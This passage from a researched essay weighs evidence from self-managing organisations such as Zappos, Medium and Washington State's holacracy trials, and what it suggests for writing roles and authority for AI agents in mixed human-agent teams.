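# What the evidence from self-managing organisations implies for delegating work to AI agents

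## How self-managing organisations work, and why they are compared with AI agents

A self-managing organisation has no manager-subordinate relationships and uses a formal system to spread authority across all its members. Members have written roles, know which decisions they can make alone, and follow a fixed procedure to change either. Holacracy and sociocracy are the best-known systems of this kind. Sociocracy developed in the Netherlands in the twentieth century. Holacracy came later, from Ternary, an American software company that had first used sociocracy.

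These systems now interest people who don't want to abolish managers, because companies have begun to hand long stretches of work to AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. Somebody has to write down what such an agent is for, what it may decide and who can change its instructions. Self-managing organisations had to write down the same things for people, and researchers have studied the results.

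### Authority with and without managers

Most large companies run on a managerial hierarchy, a form that took hold in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. *Self-managing organizations* (Lee and Edmondson, 2017) breaks it into two parts, authority and accountability. Authority means that people report to a manager who directs their tasks, reviews their performance and in many cases hires and fires them. Accountability, in the everyday sense, means that a manager answers for the work of everyone below them. Holacracy uses "accountability" for something narrower, so "answerability" is a better name for the duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences.

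Both parts run through the same person, so subordinates know whom to ask and outsiders know whom to blame. Managers can also settle disagreements quickly and keep control of work that no contract could specify in full. But Lee and Edmondson cite a long line of research which found that managerial hierarchies cope well with stable conditions and known tasks, and badly with rapid change or unfamiliar problems that cross departments.

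They define a self-managing organisation by three criteria. It must decentralise authority radically, by which they mean that nobody reports to a boss. It must do so through a formal system, with explicit rules about who holds which authority. And the rules must cover the whole organisation, including senior people.

The criteria exclude many arrangements with similar names. A factory whose production teams run themselves fails the third criterion if ordinary managers sit above those teams. A programme to "empower" staff usually fails the first, because the manager who delegated a decision can take it back, and often does in a conflict or crisis. In a self-managing organisation, people hold decision rights, meaning permission to decide a kind of question without asking anyone, and no one can override these rights merely by being senior. Lee and Edmondson compare the shift to this system with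 the introduction of property rights under feudalism.

Someone in a self-managing organisation still has to set strategy, design jobs, allocate people and money, carry out tasks, monitor progress, and hire and fire. Organisations differ in how much of this work they hand over to employees. In the three companies that Lee and Edmondson examined most closely, the people doing a task had full authority over how to do it. But at the online retailer Zappos, which adopted holacracy in 2013, human resources leaders and senior staff continued to hire and fire. The founder of Morning Star, a tomato processor whose employees negotiate written contracts with one another, kept control of strategy. At the games company Valve, employees chose their own projects, and their choices largely determined which games the company made. Authority was unequal in all three companies, and informal status was especially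 important at Valve.

### How holacracy works

An organisation takes up holacracy by adopting a written constitution. Those who hold power, typically a chief executive or a board, sign it as "ratifiers" and cede their power to run the organisation to its rules. They can still amend or repeal the constitution with whatever authority they used to adopt it, but while it is in force they cannot overrule people case by case. Members are bound only by the constitution, decisions made under it, agreements with colleagues and legal duties, not by unwritten expectations.

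The basic unit is the role, a written unit of work. Every role has a name and at least one of the following:

- a purpose, which is the goal the role pursues;
- accountabilities, which are ongoing activities that others may expect of it;
- domains, which are things that it alone controls, such as a budget or a customer database.

A billing role might have the purpose "customers pay the right amount on time", an accountability for sending invoices each month, and a domain over the invoicing system. Roles are small, and one person may hold several. Two years after Zappos adopted holacracy, the number of roles per employee had risen from one to 7.4. Lee and Edmondson attribute the increase mainly to roles being defined more narrowly, and much less to extra work.

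Whoever fills a role may take any action that serves its purpose or accountabilities, as long as no rule forbids it. The rules that most often restrict role-holders require them to get permission before acting in another role's domain, from whoever controls it, and authorisation before spending money. Role-holders must also respect policies, which are standing grants or limits of authority. Within these limits, they use their own judgement without needing anyone's approval.

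Roles with a shared purpose form a circle, which sets its own internal structure. Circles nest inside one another. When a role grows too large for one person, its holder can divide it into further roles, and the original role becomes a circle. The broadest circle holds the purpose of the whole organisation. The circles form a hierarchy of purposes and areas of work, but a role in a higher circle does not give its holder a general right to direct people in lower ones.

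A link is a role that belongs to two circles and carries information and authority between them. Holacracy has two kinds. The lead link, which the constitution calls the Circle Lead, represents the purpose of the broader circle inside the smaller one. This person assigns people to roles, can remove them at any time, sets priorities and covers any unfilled role. The members of the smaller circle elect the rep link, or Circle Rep, who takes their problems to the broader circle and cannot also be the lead link.

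The lead link keeps a fair amount of a manager's power. Someone who loses the lead link's confidence can lose a role overnight, and while in the role must follow the circle's official priorities. Unlike a manager, though, the lead link has no general authority to dictate how the work gets done and cannot redesign roles alone.

In holacracy, change begins with a tension, which is a gap that a role-holder sees between how things are and how they could be, such as a late delivery or a form that could be better. Role-holders must look for these gaps and try to close them. Holacracy provides two kinds of meeting for gaps they cannot close alone.

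A tactical meeting settles next steps in current work. Participants review their checklists, figures and recent progress, then list agenda items as short labels and take them one at a time. The owner of an item can ask another role for an action or a project. The person in that role must accept if the request makes sense for the role, at least when they have nothing more pressing to do. Otherwise, they must give a reason for declining or suggest another way to meet the need.

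A governance meeting can only change roles and policies and hold elections. Any member of the circle may propose a change if they can name a tension in one of their own roles and give a real example. The meeting works by consent, meaning a proposal passes unless someone has a reasoned objection. An elected facilitator enforces the procedure, and an elected secretary keeps the records and settles disputes about what the text means.

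Keeping the two meetings separate protects role-holders from the common problem of one-off favours becoming permanent duties. A colleague can ask for a piece of work in a tactical meeting, but to make it a standing expectation, someone has to propose a change to the written role in front of everyone the change affects.

### What sociocracy shares with it

Brian Robertson, Ternary's founder, described the company's earlier practice in *The Sociocratic Method*, published in strategy+business. Ternary worked in nested circles, with two people linking each circle to the next. Members made decisions by consent and gave reasons for their nominations in elections. Holacracy later included all of these practices. In one early election, a programmer received the most nominations, but his colleague Najati pointed out that the programmer was sceptical about sociocracy. The programmer accepted the argument,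 and the group elected Najati.

Sociocracy and holacracy differ in what people may do without asking. When Ternary used sociocracy, every decision needed consent unless the group had agreed on another method. The office manager could buy pencils without asking because the group had consented to a policy that let her. Holacracy lets people act freely within their roles and requires consent only for governance. Ternary's rule may have been stricter than most, because Sociocracy.info's *Gerard Endenburg* describes consent in the Dutch original as applying to policy decisions, including the choice of people for roles.

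Sociocracy and holacracy also differ in how they choose people for roles. In the *Foundations Of Sociocracy Training Reference Manual*, circles elect people to functions, tasks and roles by consent, and the next broader circle elects each circle's operational leader. In holacracy, members elect only the rep link, the facilitator and the secretary, and the lead link appoints people to the other roles. Holacracy is also much more like a legal code. Its constitution specifies who may speak at each stage of a governance meeting and what tests an objection must pass, while sociocracy has three or four principles that each organisation works out for itself.

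The French philosopher Auguste Comte coined the word "sociocracy" in 1851, according to Sociocracy For All's *Gerard Endenburg*. In 1926 the Dutch Quaker Kees Boeke founded a residential school that staff and students governed together. Every decision had to be acceptable to everyone, according to Sociocracy 3.0. One of his students, Gerard Endenburg, brought the practice to his family's electrical company. In 1970 he cut its staff from 160 to 100 to make it a laboratory for the idea, and over the next few years he developed the method of linked circles that most people now mean by sociocracy.

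### What AI agents do

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model and tools to pursue a goal over many steps. A language model alone produces only text. To make an agent, developers place the model inside a program, often called a scaffold, which gives it tools such as a database search or a payment system. The model chooses an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose the next action. This loop runs until the agent finishes or reaches a limit on time or computation.

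An agent may do a whole task alone. Or a coordinator agent may divide the task, assign the parts to other agents and assemble the results, much like a small managerial hierarchy. Agents may also work as peers, passing messages or taking items from a shared list, with no agent assigning work to another. A person can be in charge of any of these arrangements, and people can also work within them. A team in which both people and agents hold roles is a mixed team.

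METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures how much work an agent can be given at a time by its "time horizon", the length of task, in hours a skilled person would need, that the agent is likely to complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) puts the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025. On METR's largely software tasks, it has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

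The time horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent takes, and agents typically finish several times faster than people do. An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length may still be reliable on some of them and consistently fail others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of an agent built on GPT-5, an older OpenAI model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who repeatedly delegates the same kinds of work can therefore hope to learn which are safe to hand over.

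A more serious reservation is that METR has mostly used self-contained software problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and has compared agents with capable newcomers who know nothing of the project's history. Ordinary jobs are messier. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the current flagships of Anthropic and OpenAI, on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. A long time horizon is good evidence that an agent can work unattended for a long while on a well-defined problem, but much weaker evidence that it can do work that depends on knowing the organisation.

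### Where the comparison holds and where it stops

Self-managing organisations and teams with AI agents both delegate work without supervising each step. A person in a holacracy role may make dozens of decisions between meetings, and an agent may take hundreds of actions before anyone looks at the result. Control therefore has to come mostly from what people agree beforehand: what the work is, what the person or agent doing it may decide, and how to change these terms when they turn out to be wrong.

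Holacracy and AI agents also both rely on text. Under Holacracy, unwritten expectations carry no authority. An agent that starts a task without a record of the organisation's habits has little to go on besides its written instructions, and METR's newcomer is in much the same position. A role description that is too vague for a new colleague to act on will probably also be too vague for an agent.

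But the designers of these systems had people in mind. The holacracy constitution defines a role as something that "a person can fill". Members agree to its terms, can normally resign from a role they dislike, and can make agreements with colleagues to suit their own preferences. The case for self-management also rests partly on human needs. Lee and Edmondson trace the demand for it to rapid change, the growth of knowledge work, and a wish for meaning at work. The chief executive of Zappos said the right structure would release his employees' creativity and energy.

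People in these organisations have careers to protect and status to gain or lose, and they can sign contracts and be held liable in court. An AI agent has no career and no legal standing of its own, so a study in which self-management made employees more committed gives little reason to expect the same of agents. A study in which neither of two badly written roles covered a piece of work may be much more relevant, because the problem was in how the roles were written.

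### A refund team

In an invented example, three people and four AI agents handle refunds for an online retailer. Their team forms a circle within the larger customer-service circle.

| Member | Work |
|---|---|
| Ruth | Lead link; assigns roles and sets priorities |
| Karim | Writes the refund rules and handles disputed cases; elected rep link |
| Joan | Controls the refund budget, which is her role's domain |
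| Coordinator agent | Divides the queue of requests and assigns the parts |
| Intake agent | Reads each request and finds the matching order |
| Assessment agent | Checks the claim against the refund rules |
| Payment agent | Sends the money and records the payment |

The customer database is another team's domain, so the refund team may consult it but needs permission to change it.

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The coordinator agent passes the message to the intake agent, which finds the order. The assessment agent checks the date and photograph against Karim's rules, and the payment agent refunds the customer, normally without any person seeing the case.

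Then Karim notices that customers who bought without an account have no order number to quote, so the intake agent has been sending their requests back as incomplete. He can ask in a tactical meeting for a search by email address to clear the forty requests now waiting. If he wants the intake role to match every future request to an order, even without an order number, he has to bring a proposal to a governance meeting.

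## Which organisations adopted these systems, and which gave them up

The two best-known companies to adopt holacracy later moved away from it. The publishing platform Medium dropped it in March 2016, and Zappos brought managers back over the next few years. Several smaller companies have kept it longer, and the Dutch mortgage adviser Viisi was still using it in June 2026, after about ten years. Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of adopters that abandon holacracy.

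### Zappos

Zappos, which Amazon has owned since 2009, had about 1,500 employees and was easily the largest company to use holacracy. Its chief executive, Tony Hsieh, worried that it was becoming bureaucratic. He heard Robertson speak at a conference in 2012, and in early 2013 the human resources department became the first to try the system. *How a Radical Shift Left Zappos Reeling* (Reingold, 2016) describes employees frustrated by endless meetings and confused about who did what. Others gained from the change, including a customer service employee who had wanted to join the company's culture team. His manager had blocked the move, but no longer had the power to do so under holacracy.

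By March 2015, 85% of Zappos had begun the transition to self-management, according to Business Insider. Tony Hsieh, the chief executive, then announced in a memo that the company would effectively have no people managers from 30 April. He asked employees to commit to self-management or leave with at least three months' salary as severance. Long-serving staff got a month's salary for each year they had worked.

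Journalists described what followed as an exodus, and most reported that 18% of the staff took the offer. By the April deadline, 210 people had accepted, or 14% of the company. Another 150 were moving Zappos's website onto Amazon's systems, a project called Super Cloud, and Hsieh gave them until January 2016 to decide. Fifty of them left, which brought the total to 260 people, the reported 18%.

The figure counts everyone who accepted money to leave, whatever their reason. French (2016) blamed the departures on the company's "unorthodox management style", but Hsieh told the journalist Greg Ferenstein, in *The Zappos Exodus Wasn't About Holacracy, Says Tony Hsieh*, that about half of those who took the offer did so because the terms were too good to refuse. The average payment was about five and a half months' salary, and leavers could apply to come back after a year. Hsieh had an obvious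 interest in this explanation, and he told Business Insider that it was an anecdotal guess. If he was right, about 130 people may have left because of the change in management.

Some of the 260 would have left that year anyway. Zappos told Ferenstein in writing that its turnover was about 20% in both 2013 and 2014, and about 30% in 2015. But the 18% also leaves out people who disliked the new system and quit without severance pay. Reingold reports that 11% of the staff left without a package, though she does not give their reasons. Quartz's *Is holacracy the future of work or a management cult?* inflates the number who left over the ultimatum to a third of the staff, which is more than the total who left for any reason that year.

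The views of employees who stayed are better evidence of trouble. In *Fortune* magazine's employee survey, Zappos's scores fell on 48 of 58 questions, and the company dropped off the list of best employers for the first time in eight years. Joost Minnaar, a co-founder of Corporate Rebels, which promotes and teaches self-management, visited at about that time. In *Zappos's Evolution* (2021), he recalls that some employees liked holacracy but most were sceptical. However, the effect of holacracy is hard to separate from the effects of Super Cloud and a new sales strategy, which both began in 2014.

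Zappos retreated from holacracy gradually. Quartz reported in about 2020 that the company had abandoned the rigid meetings and brought back managers, but kept its nested circles. John Bunch, who had helped to lead the original change, said that Zappos had faced "big challenges" in its business figures and wanted employees to focus on customers again.

By March 2017 Zappos had begun to run its teams like small businesses. Each had its own profit-and-loss account and sold its services to other teams at market rates. Teams now had to earn their annual budgets instead of requesting them from a finance committee. Zappos still aimed to spread authority, but it relied more on prices and less on holacracy's procedures.

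### Medium and other exits

Medium adopted holacracy in 2012 under Ev Williams, a co-founder of Twitter. Its head of operations, Andy Doyle, later announced that the company was giving the system up, in a blog post quoted in *Management Changes at Medium* (Reingold, 2016). Doyle wrote that the company had changed and that holacracy "was getting in the way of the work", but he denied that the system had failed.

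Doyle said Medium had found it hard to coordinate large efforts, had been slowed by record-keeping, and had struggled with holacracy's reputation as cultish, according to The Meridian Star's *Why is it so hard to change how we manage ourselves?* (2016). Jason Stirman, who ran holacracy at Medium alongside an estimated 40 other roles, said the worst problem was teaching it to new employees. But Doyle also told Bloomberg that the system had helped people take the initiative when the company was young.

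Robertson replied that Medium had never fully committed to holacracy, and compared the company to someone who hammers nails with a screwdriver and blames the tool. He has also said that holacracy takes five to ten years to become established. Medium left after four years, which is too early by that standard, and it is hard to see what would count as evidence against the system if every such departure can be dismissed in this way.

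Other organisations gave up holacracy more quickly. Hsieh's Downtown Project, an attempt to redevelop part of central Las Vegas, dropped it in 2014. Hsieh said the project had adopted it too early. A Google Cloud team of 75 people abandoned it in 2016 after a minor reorganisation, when a new leader withdrew the team's ratification. Brian Haney, an engineer who had championed the trial, told Quartz that his colleagues had seen no reason to change a team that was working. He regretted not setting a clearer objective or collecting any measurements.

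The software company GitHub also brought in managers, but it had not used holacracy. From its start in 2008 it had no managers or job titles, and employees grouped themselves around the ideas that interested them most. It therefore lacked the formal system of authority that Lee and Edmondson require of a self-managing organisation.

GitHub began to appoint managers in 2014, soon after a developer said she had faced gender bias and pressure to leave. An internal investigation found that a co-founder had acted inappropriately, and he resigned. Julio Avalos, who later became chief business officer, told Bloomberg that employees had not known whom to ask about a conflict with a colleague or their own performance. These problems show the risk of removing managers and putting little in their place. By 2016 GitHub had about 600 employees, and it credited its department heads with more frequent product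 updates and a partnership with IBM.

### Ternary's move from sociocracy to holacracy

Endenburg had an owner's authority and several years to get sociocracy working. Adopting it was harder for the employees of Ternary, which Robertson co-founded in 2001. He visited Endenburg in the Netherlands, introduced the core ideas of sociocracy soon afterwards, and then kept altering the system as he read about other methods.

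Former employees told Quartz about constant meetings and experiments that seemed unrelated to their work. One of them, Patrick Gallen, said the company had focused so much on how it worked that it was failing its customers. Robertson eventually stepped down as chief executive. When his successor proposed a return to more traditional management, Robertson rejected the plan because it did not fit holacracy.

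Ternary closed in 2008. Quartz attributes the closure partly to its experiments with sociocracy and holacracy and partly to weak demand during the recession. Robertson later admitted that he had still been holding on to power and using the system to his own advantage. His business partner pressed him to write down more of the rules, and these grew into holacracy's constitution.

### Organisations that kept holacracy

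Voys, a telecommunications company in the Dutch city of Groningen, adopted holacracy when it grew beyond 20 people. It had more than 100 people by the time Minnaar's *The Voys Way* (2024) was published. In 2015 it split off its software developers into a sister company, Devhouse Spindle, because work was getting done but nobody was sure who was responsible for it. Spindle used holacracy from its first day.

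Starting fresh spared Spindle the resistance of people with something to lose, but roles still came into conflict. Ruz (2022), in *The Holacracy Constitution*, reports that colleagues then tended to look for a solution everyone agreed with, although holacracy does not require one. Spindle sometimes gave a single role control of a whole process to prevent such conflicts, but some colleagues objected that such a role looked like a manager under another name.

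In 2024 the two founders of Voys also transferred all their shares to a foundation, under terms that prevent anyone from selling the company and require its profits to serve its purpose. The new governing board consists of an employee, a client representative and a guardian of the company's mission (Lorenzo, *Voys*, 2025). This should make self-management less dependent on the founders, and it rules out a sale to a buyer who would prefer to have managers.

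Kahler Financial, a firm of financial advisers in South Dakota, had a slower start. Rick Kahler introduced holacracy in about 2015 so that he could step back from managing people. To save money, he hired coaches for short periods and did not train everyone fully, and the firm later had to repeat the work. Employees kept asking Kahler to approve decisions that were now theirs, and he found it hard to stay out of them. The firm eventually used holacracy's procedures to limit the power of his roles and let someone else arbitrate. He told Ruz that the system was expensive and hard to learn, but that the benefits outweighed these drawbacks.

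Snapper, a New Zealand ticketing company with 60 employees, turned to holacracy in 2016 because its independent teams were duplicating work and losing touch with one another. Sandy Mamoli, who consulted for the company, reports in *Holacracy for Humans* (2019) that Snapper first arranged its circles by function, such as marketing and finance, and later needed only one meeting to rearrange them around results for customers. Mamoli thinks holacracy amplifies a company's existing culture, so a company with closed departments and power struggles would get more of both.

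Large organisations have tried holacracy in some of their units. Mercedes-Benz.io, the carmaker's digital subsidiary, founded in 2016, called holacracy its operating system in *Hola-what?!* (2019). Ackermann, Schell and Kopp interviewed experts for *How Mercedes-Benz addresses digital transformation using Holacracy* (2021) and found that working life there had become more meaningful but also more demanding. Washington State's technology agency has also tried holacracy.

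Viisi has the most recent record of use. In *Holacracy disadvantages* (2026), Minnaar reports that the company follows holacracy but keeps testing and amending it, and that some employees are still very sceptical. Marc-Peter Pijper, who speaks for the company's approach, says the company would switch if something better came along.

| Organisation | Start of holacracy | Latest report of use |
|---|---|---|
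| Viisi | By about 2016 | June 2026, Minnaar |
| Voys | When it passed 20 employees | September 2025, Lorenzo |
| Spindle | 2015 | February 2022, Ruz |
| Kahler Financial | About 2015 | February 2022, Ruz |
| Mercedes-Benz.io | By 2019 | 2021, Ackermann and colleagues |
| Snapper | 2016 | September 2019, Mamoli |

Voys very probably still uses holacracy in 2026, but it is less certain that Spindle and Mercedes-Benz.io do.

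### Why organisations left

The most common complaint is about time. Medium's staff had too many records to keep, and Ternary's had too many meetings. Bud Caddell, a former consultant at the firm Undercurrent, told Reingold that holacracy was rigid and too complex and had drawn attention away from customers. Zappos gave a similar reason for its later changes. AI agents could take over much of the record-keeping without resenting it. But people would still have to read the records and decide on changes to the rules, so a team of people and agents could easily produce more procedure than the people can follow.

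Medium and GitHub both had trouble coordinating teams, although Medium had detailed rules and GitHub had very few. Both may have lacked a person with the authority to direct several teams at once. Snapper is a counterexample, since it adopted holacracy to improve coordination and was satisfied with the result, but it had only 60 people. Because this difficulty has little to do with human feelings, teams of agents that divide up a large job could run into it as well.

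Holacracy is also hard to learn. In 2016 HolacracyOne, Robertson's consultancy, charged between $50,000 and $500,000 for its advice and $4,000 a seat for seminars. Stirman estimated that proper training would take new employees at Medium away from their work for a week. Companies that kept the system tended to accept the need for training, though sometimes late. Corporate Rebels describes one long-term user that trained people too lightly at first. The company now runs workshops and role plays for new employees, and a chat channel where colleagues answer questions by quoting the constitution. A developer can put the rules into an agent's instructions at the start of every task, so in a team of people and agents, the people should need most of the training.

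Changes of leadership played a larger part in some exits. Google's trial ended under a new team leader, and GitHub appointed managers within months of a change of chief executive. Undercurrent dissolved under new management when its parent company went bankrupt, which makes it a poor test of holacracy. Leaders who adopt the constitution can repeal it, and in practice so can their successors. Quartz cites a remark by Jeffrey Pfeffer of Stanford University that such systems usually come from benevolent dictators, and that only these leaders keep the company from returning to hierarchy. Hsieh fits the description, since he abolished managers at Zappos by decree.

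The remaining reason is that old differences in power survived the new structure. Nonprofit Quarterly (2017) describes a social justice organisation that gave up holacracy. Its senior managers, who were mostly white, had proposed the system as a way to share power. Some employees found it liberating. Others, mostly people of colour, felt that the same people were still getting their way. When they complained, supporters of holacracy answered that the organisation was not applying it properly. The organisation went back to a hierarchy, with much ill feeling. This is one anonymous case, told by a critic, but employees at Zappos also complained to Reingold of favouritism and of former managers who tried to rebuild their position inside the circles.

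### Why the failure rate is unknown

All these organisations chose to adopt the system, and usually a founder or chief executive was already enthusiastic. Snapper was doing well before it started, and Spindle's staff were keen to learn. If such companies prosper, holacracy may have helped them, or they might have prospered without it. Stated reasons for leaving are also weak evidence, because a company that has just publicly dropped a system will prefer an explanation that reflects well on its leaders.

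The success stories also come mostly from people with a stake in them. Mamoli was Snapper's consultant, Rick Kahler contributed to the article about his own firm, and Lorenzo wrote about Voys for an award that celebrates progressive companies. Deloitte's paper with Maastricht University, *Holacracy driving Sustainable Future Winners*, presents companies including Viisi and the training marketplace Springest as future winners. Cases chosen for their success cannot show how often adopters succeed.

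Press coverage has the opposite bias. Zappos and Medium were famous before they adopted holacracy, so their troubles made national news. Reporters will not cover a company of 30 people that stops holding governance meetings, or one that has held them for ten years without incident.

Estimates of the number of adopters vary widely, and many come from the promoters. Reingold put the number of companies using holacracy at about 300 in 2016. About two years later, HolacracyOne counted a few hundred clients and estimated that 1,000 organisations had adopted its methods. According to Robertson's current biography in *About Holacracy, the Practice*, "tens of thousands of companies" have embraced his methods and ideas. That could include companies that have borrowed only the format of the tactical meeting, as Robertson encourages them to do.

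Calculating an abandonment rate would require a full list of adopters from some past year and a check on what happened to each. Rienstra's *Holacracy Experiences, Cases, and in Broader Perspective* cites a list of more than 200 users, but the list includes only organisations that agreed to appear, and Rienstra considers the true number impossible to know.

Even with a full list of adopters, we would have to decide what counts as giving up. Zappos restored its managers but kept its circles. Minnaar quotes a woman who spent four exhausting years at a company that called itself holacratic the whole time. Its lead links acted as managers, and a proposal had little chance in a governance meeting unless the person making it had built support beforehand. A survey that asked companies whether they still used holacracy would probably have counted her company as a success.

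## What has been measured about speed and performance

Nobody has yet shown that holacracy helps an organisation get good results sooner. The most striking claim, that it made decision-making ten times faster in Washington State's government, rests on how quickly about 20 people got through their meeting agendas. Most of the stronger studies test something narrower than holacracy, such as giving government purchasing officers more freedom to buy.

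### The Washington State pilot

Washington State competes with Microsoft and Amazon for technology staff and cannot match their pay. Michael DeAngelo, its deputy chief information officer, hoped that self-management would make the state a more attractive employer. In early 2015 he began a holacracy pilot with about 20 people in the Office of the Chief Information Officer (OCIO). Later that year the office merged with two other state IT organisations to form Washington Technology Solutions, or WaTech, which had about 550 employees. The pilot continued in one of WaTech's divisions.

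The average time the group took to raise, discuss and settle an operational issue in a tactical meeting fell from 20 minutes to about two, according to DeAngelo's *The Holacracy Experiment in Washington (State) Government*. A one-hour meeting typically covered 20 to 24 issues, and *Modernizing Government* (Takken and Deangelo, 2017) gives a record of 34. Over the same period, the group's empowerment score rose from 60% to 90%.

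*Technology Employer of Choice Initiative* (2016), an award application by Washington State OCIO, soon broadened the claim, stating that the organisation "made decisions and took action ten times faster" after the pilot. But the pilot had timed only the discussion of each issue, and nobody had timed the action that followed.

The figures don't compare holacracy with a managerial hierarchy either. The 20 minutes was the group's speed when it began holacracy and was still learning a strict, unfamiliar format, and most groups that practise a meeting format for a year will get faster at it. After five months DeAngelo admitted, in Enlivening Edge's *Talking about Holacracy inside the organization*, that his office had never measured how it resolved operational issues before the pilot, so the data could not show that holacracy was better. In his later account he again asked whether the group had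 improved its results or had only become better at holacracy.

There was no comparison group to help rule out other explanations. The members may have come to know one another better, or begun to bring smaller issues. An hour spent on 24 minor requests may achieve less than an hour spent on one hard problem. An item in a tactical meeting also counts as finished once its owner has a next step, even if that step is a long conversation with a colleague the next day.

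Holacracy also added meetings. According to Organization Builders' *Holacracy allows me to treat people like adults*, DeAngelo told engineers from the City of Amsterdam that tactical meetings had replaced the old staff meetings, but governance meetings took extra time, a lot of it at first. But he also said he used to spend 80% of his time on matters that needed a manager's input, and now spent 80% on the substance of the work. This is one person's estimate, but if it is accurate, the hours he saved may matter more than the minutes saved per issue.

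The empowerment score is narrower than its name suggests. *Can evolving past the hierarchy make us more efficient?*, a state slide deck from Results Washington, defines it as employees' confidence in their own ability to resolve impediments. Takken and DeAngelo describe it as the share of employees who felt able to resolve their own issues. By that definition, a rise from 60% to 90% in a group of 20 would mean that about six people had changed their answer. An early version of the poll asked people to hold up one to five fingers to show how happy they were with their ability to get impediments resolved. People may be reluctant to give a low score when their colleagues can see it.

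The score in that early poll began high, fell as people grew frustrated with how burdensome the process was, and then recovered from roughly 3.4 to 4.1 as they learned the rules. It generally dipped when a new member joined. Survey results could therefore be misleadingly bad a few weeks after an organisation adopts holacracy, or misleadingly good if only experienced members are surveyed.

### Three kinds of speed

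An organisation can be fast in three ways. Time to decide runs from when someone raises an issue until people agree on a next step. Time to act runs until someone has carried out that step. Time to a good result runs until the problem is solved and stays solved, including any time spent redoing work.

The pilot measured only part of the time to decide, because the clock started when the issue came up in the meeting. In a team that meets weekly, an issue may wait several days for a decision that takes two minutes. Holacracy may save the most time on decisions that never reach a meeting, because a role-holder can go ahead without asking a manager, as they once had to. The pilot's figures exclude these decisions, so they may understate holacracy's advantage as easily as overstate it.

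One episode from the pilot shows that a quick decision can fail to produce action. Some employees wanted a manager to make a decision that any of them could have made. They got a governance meeting to create a role for the work, knowing that nobody would fill it, so that the work would fall to the lead link. They cheered when the proposal passed. In a tally of resolved issues, this would be counted as a success, even though the lead link was free to put the new work at the bottom of the list.

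Something similar could happen to the refund team from the earlier example. Karim asks for a search by email address, and the tactical meeting agrees within two minutes. Ruth changes the intake agent's instructions three days later, and the agent clears the forty waiting requests that afternoon. But two customers share an address, so one receives the other's refund, and Joan needs another week to correct the mistake. The team took two minutes to decide, three days to act and ten days to get a good result. If they had talked for twenty minutes, someone might have thought of shared addresses and avoided the extra week of work.

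AI agents can make the time to act very short. Deciding what to ask for and reviewing the results then take up more of the total time, and a bad decision affects many cases before anyone notices it. Agents make measurement easier because the software around them can record when each action took place, but people still have to define a good result. The refund team might count a refund as successful if no customer or colleague reopens the case within 30 days.

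### The controlled trial

DeAngelo wanted better evidence than the pilot could supply, so WaTech designed a larger trial with Michael Lee, then a researcher at Harvard Business School and later Edmondson's co-author on *Self-managing organizations*. In April 2016, about 14 teams with 130 people began using holacracy, while another 14 teams with about the same number of people in total carried on as before. The trial was to last twelve months, and Lee planned to survey both groups at the start, midpoint and end. Students from a nearby college observed meetings and interviewed staff.

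Before anyone knew which teams would use holacracy, WaTech let all its teams, nearly 600 people in total, choose whether to take part. A team could join if its manager and a majority of its members agreed, and nearly half the organisation did. The organisers then used baseline data to divide the volunteers into two groups that were similar on several measures.

The order of these steps matters because it meant that both groups WaTech compared had volunteered. If it had compared enthusiastic teams that took up holacracy with reluctant teams that refused it, any difference might have come from the enthusiasm. The case histories of companies such as Snapper and Spindle have no such control.

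The trial's results would apply to teams willing to try holacracy, and might not hold for teams that had it imposed on them, as at Zappos. The holacracy teams also received training and coaching, partly from HolacracyOne, and could have improved because of the attention. Because whole teams switched together, the trial compared 28 teams rather than 260 separate people, so it could have detected a large effect on performance but might easily have missed a modest one.

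WaTech does not appear to have published the results. In October 2017, about six months after the trial was due to end, the state's departing chief information officer, Michael Cockrill, discussed it in Route Fifty's *Washington State's CIO on the Impending ‘Sea Change’ in Purchasing Government IT* (2017). The statistical results were still coming in, and he said only that "some people liked it, some people didn't". Organization Builders reports that WaTech approved holacracy as an option for any team while it still lacked quantitative data, which may have been before Cockrill spoke.

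Some of the findings probably appear in a later working paper, *Is flat for everyone?* (Lee and Green, 2022), which describes a randomised field experiment with decentralisation inside a single organisation. The abstract does not name the organisation, but this is the same Michael Lee, and the design fits. Green's *Curriculum Vitae* (2020) lists an earlier version, with "self-management" in its title, as in preparation for a journal in 2020.

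The abstract of *Is Flat for Everyone?* reports that decentralisation in the experiment made high performers more engaged, more satisfied with their jobs and more inclined to stay, but had the opposite effect on low performers. An average across all employees could hide both changes, so Cockrill's vague summary may have been quite accurate. These findings describe how people experienced their work and don't show whether the decentralised teams worked faster or better.

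Accounts of the trial also disagree about its size. The award application says nearly 300 people took part, half of them using holacracy, which roughly matches DeAngelo's figures. Route Fifty reports that 200 people worked without managers. *A Post-Pandemic Twist on Work, Software and Productivity*, a Governing column written during the pandemic, says WaTech began with a pool of 600 people, ended up with a team of 20, recorded "double-digit gains in productivity and job satisfaction", and could not make holacracy scale.

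The column has probably merged the trial with the pilot. Twenty was the size of the pilot, and 600 was roughly the number of people WaTech later invited to volunteer. The double-digit gains may also come from the pilot, though it never measured productivity. The column also wrongly lists GitHub, which had never used holacracy, among the organisations that could not make it scale. It may be right that holacracy did not spread through WaTech. DeAngelo said that some teams had failed to shift power, mainly because of how their former managers led.

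### Moving authority closer to the work

Holacracy changes meetings, job descriptions and managers' powers at once, so even a perfect trial could not easily show which change mattered. Several studies have instead tested one part of it, giving more authority to people closer to the work while leaving the rest of the hierarchy in place.

The most convincing evidence comes from the Pakistani province of Punjab, where officers who buy goods for the government need monitors to approve their purchases. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, by Bandiera, Best and colleagues, reports an experiment with 600 of these officers in 26 districts. The experiment shifted authority from the monitors to some of the officers. Autonomy alone cut the prices officers paid by 9% without reducing quality. The effect was stronger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial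 year.

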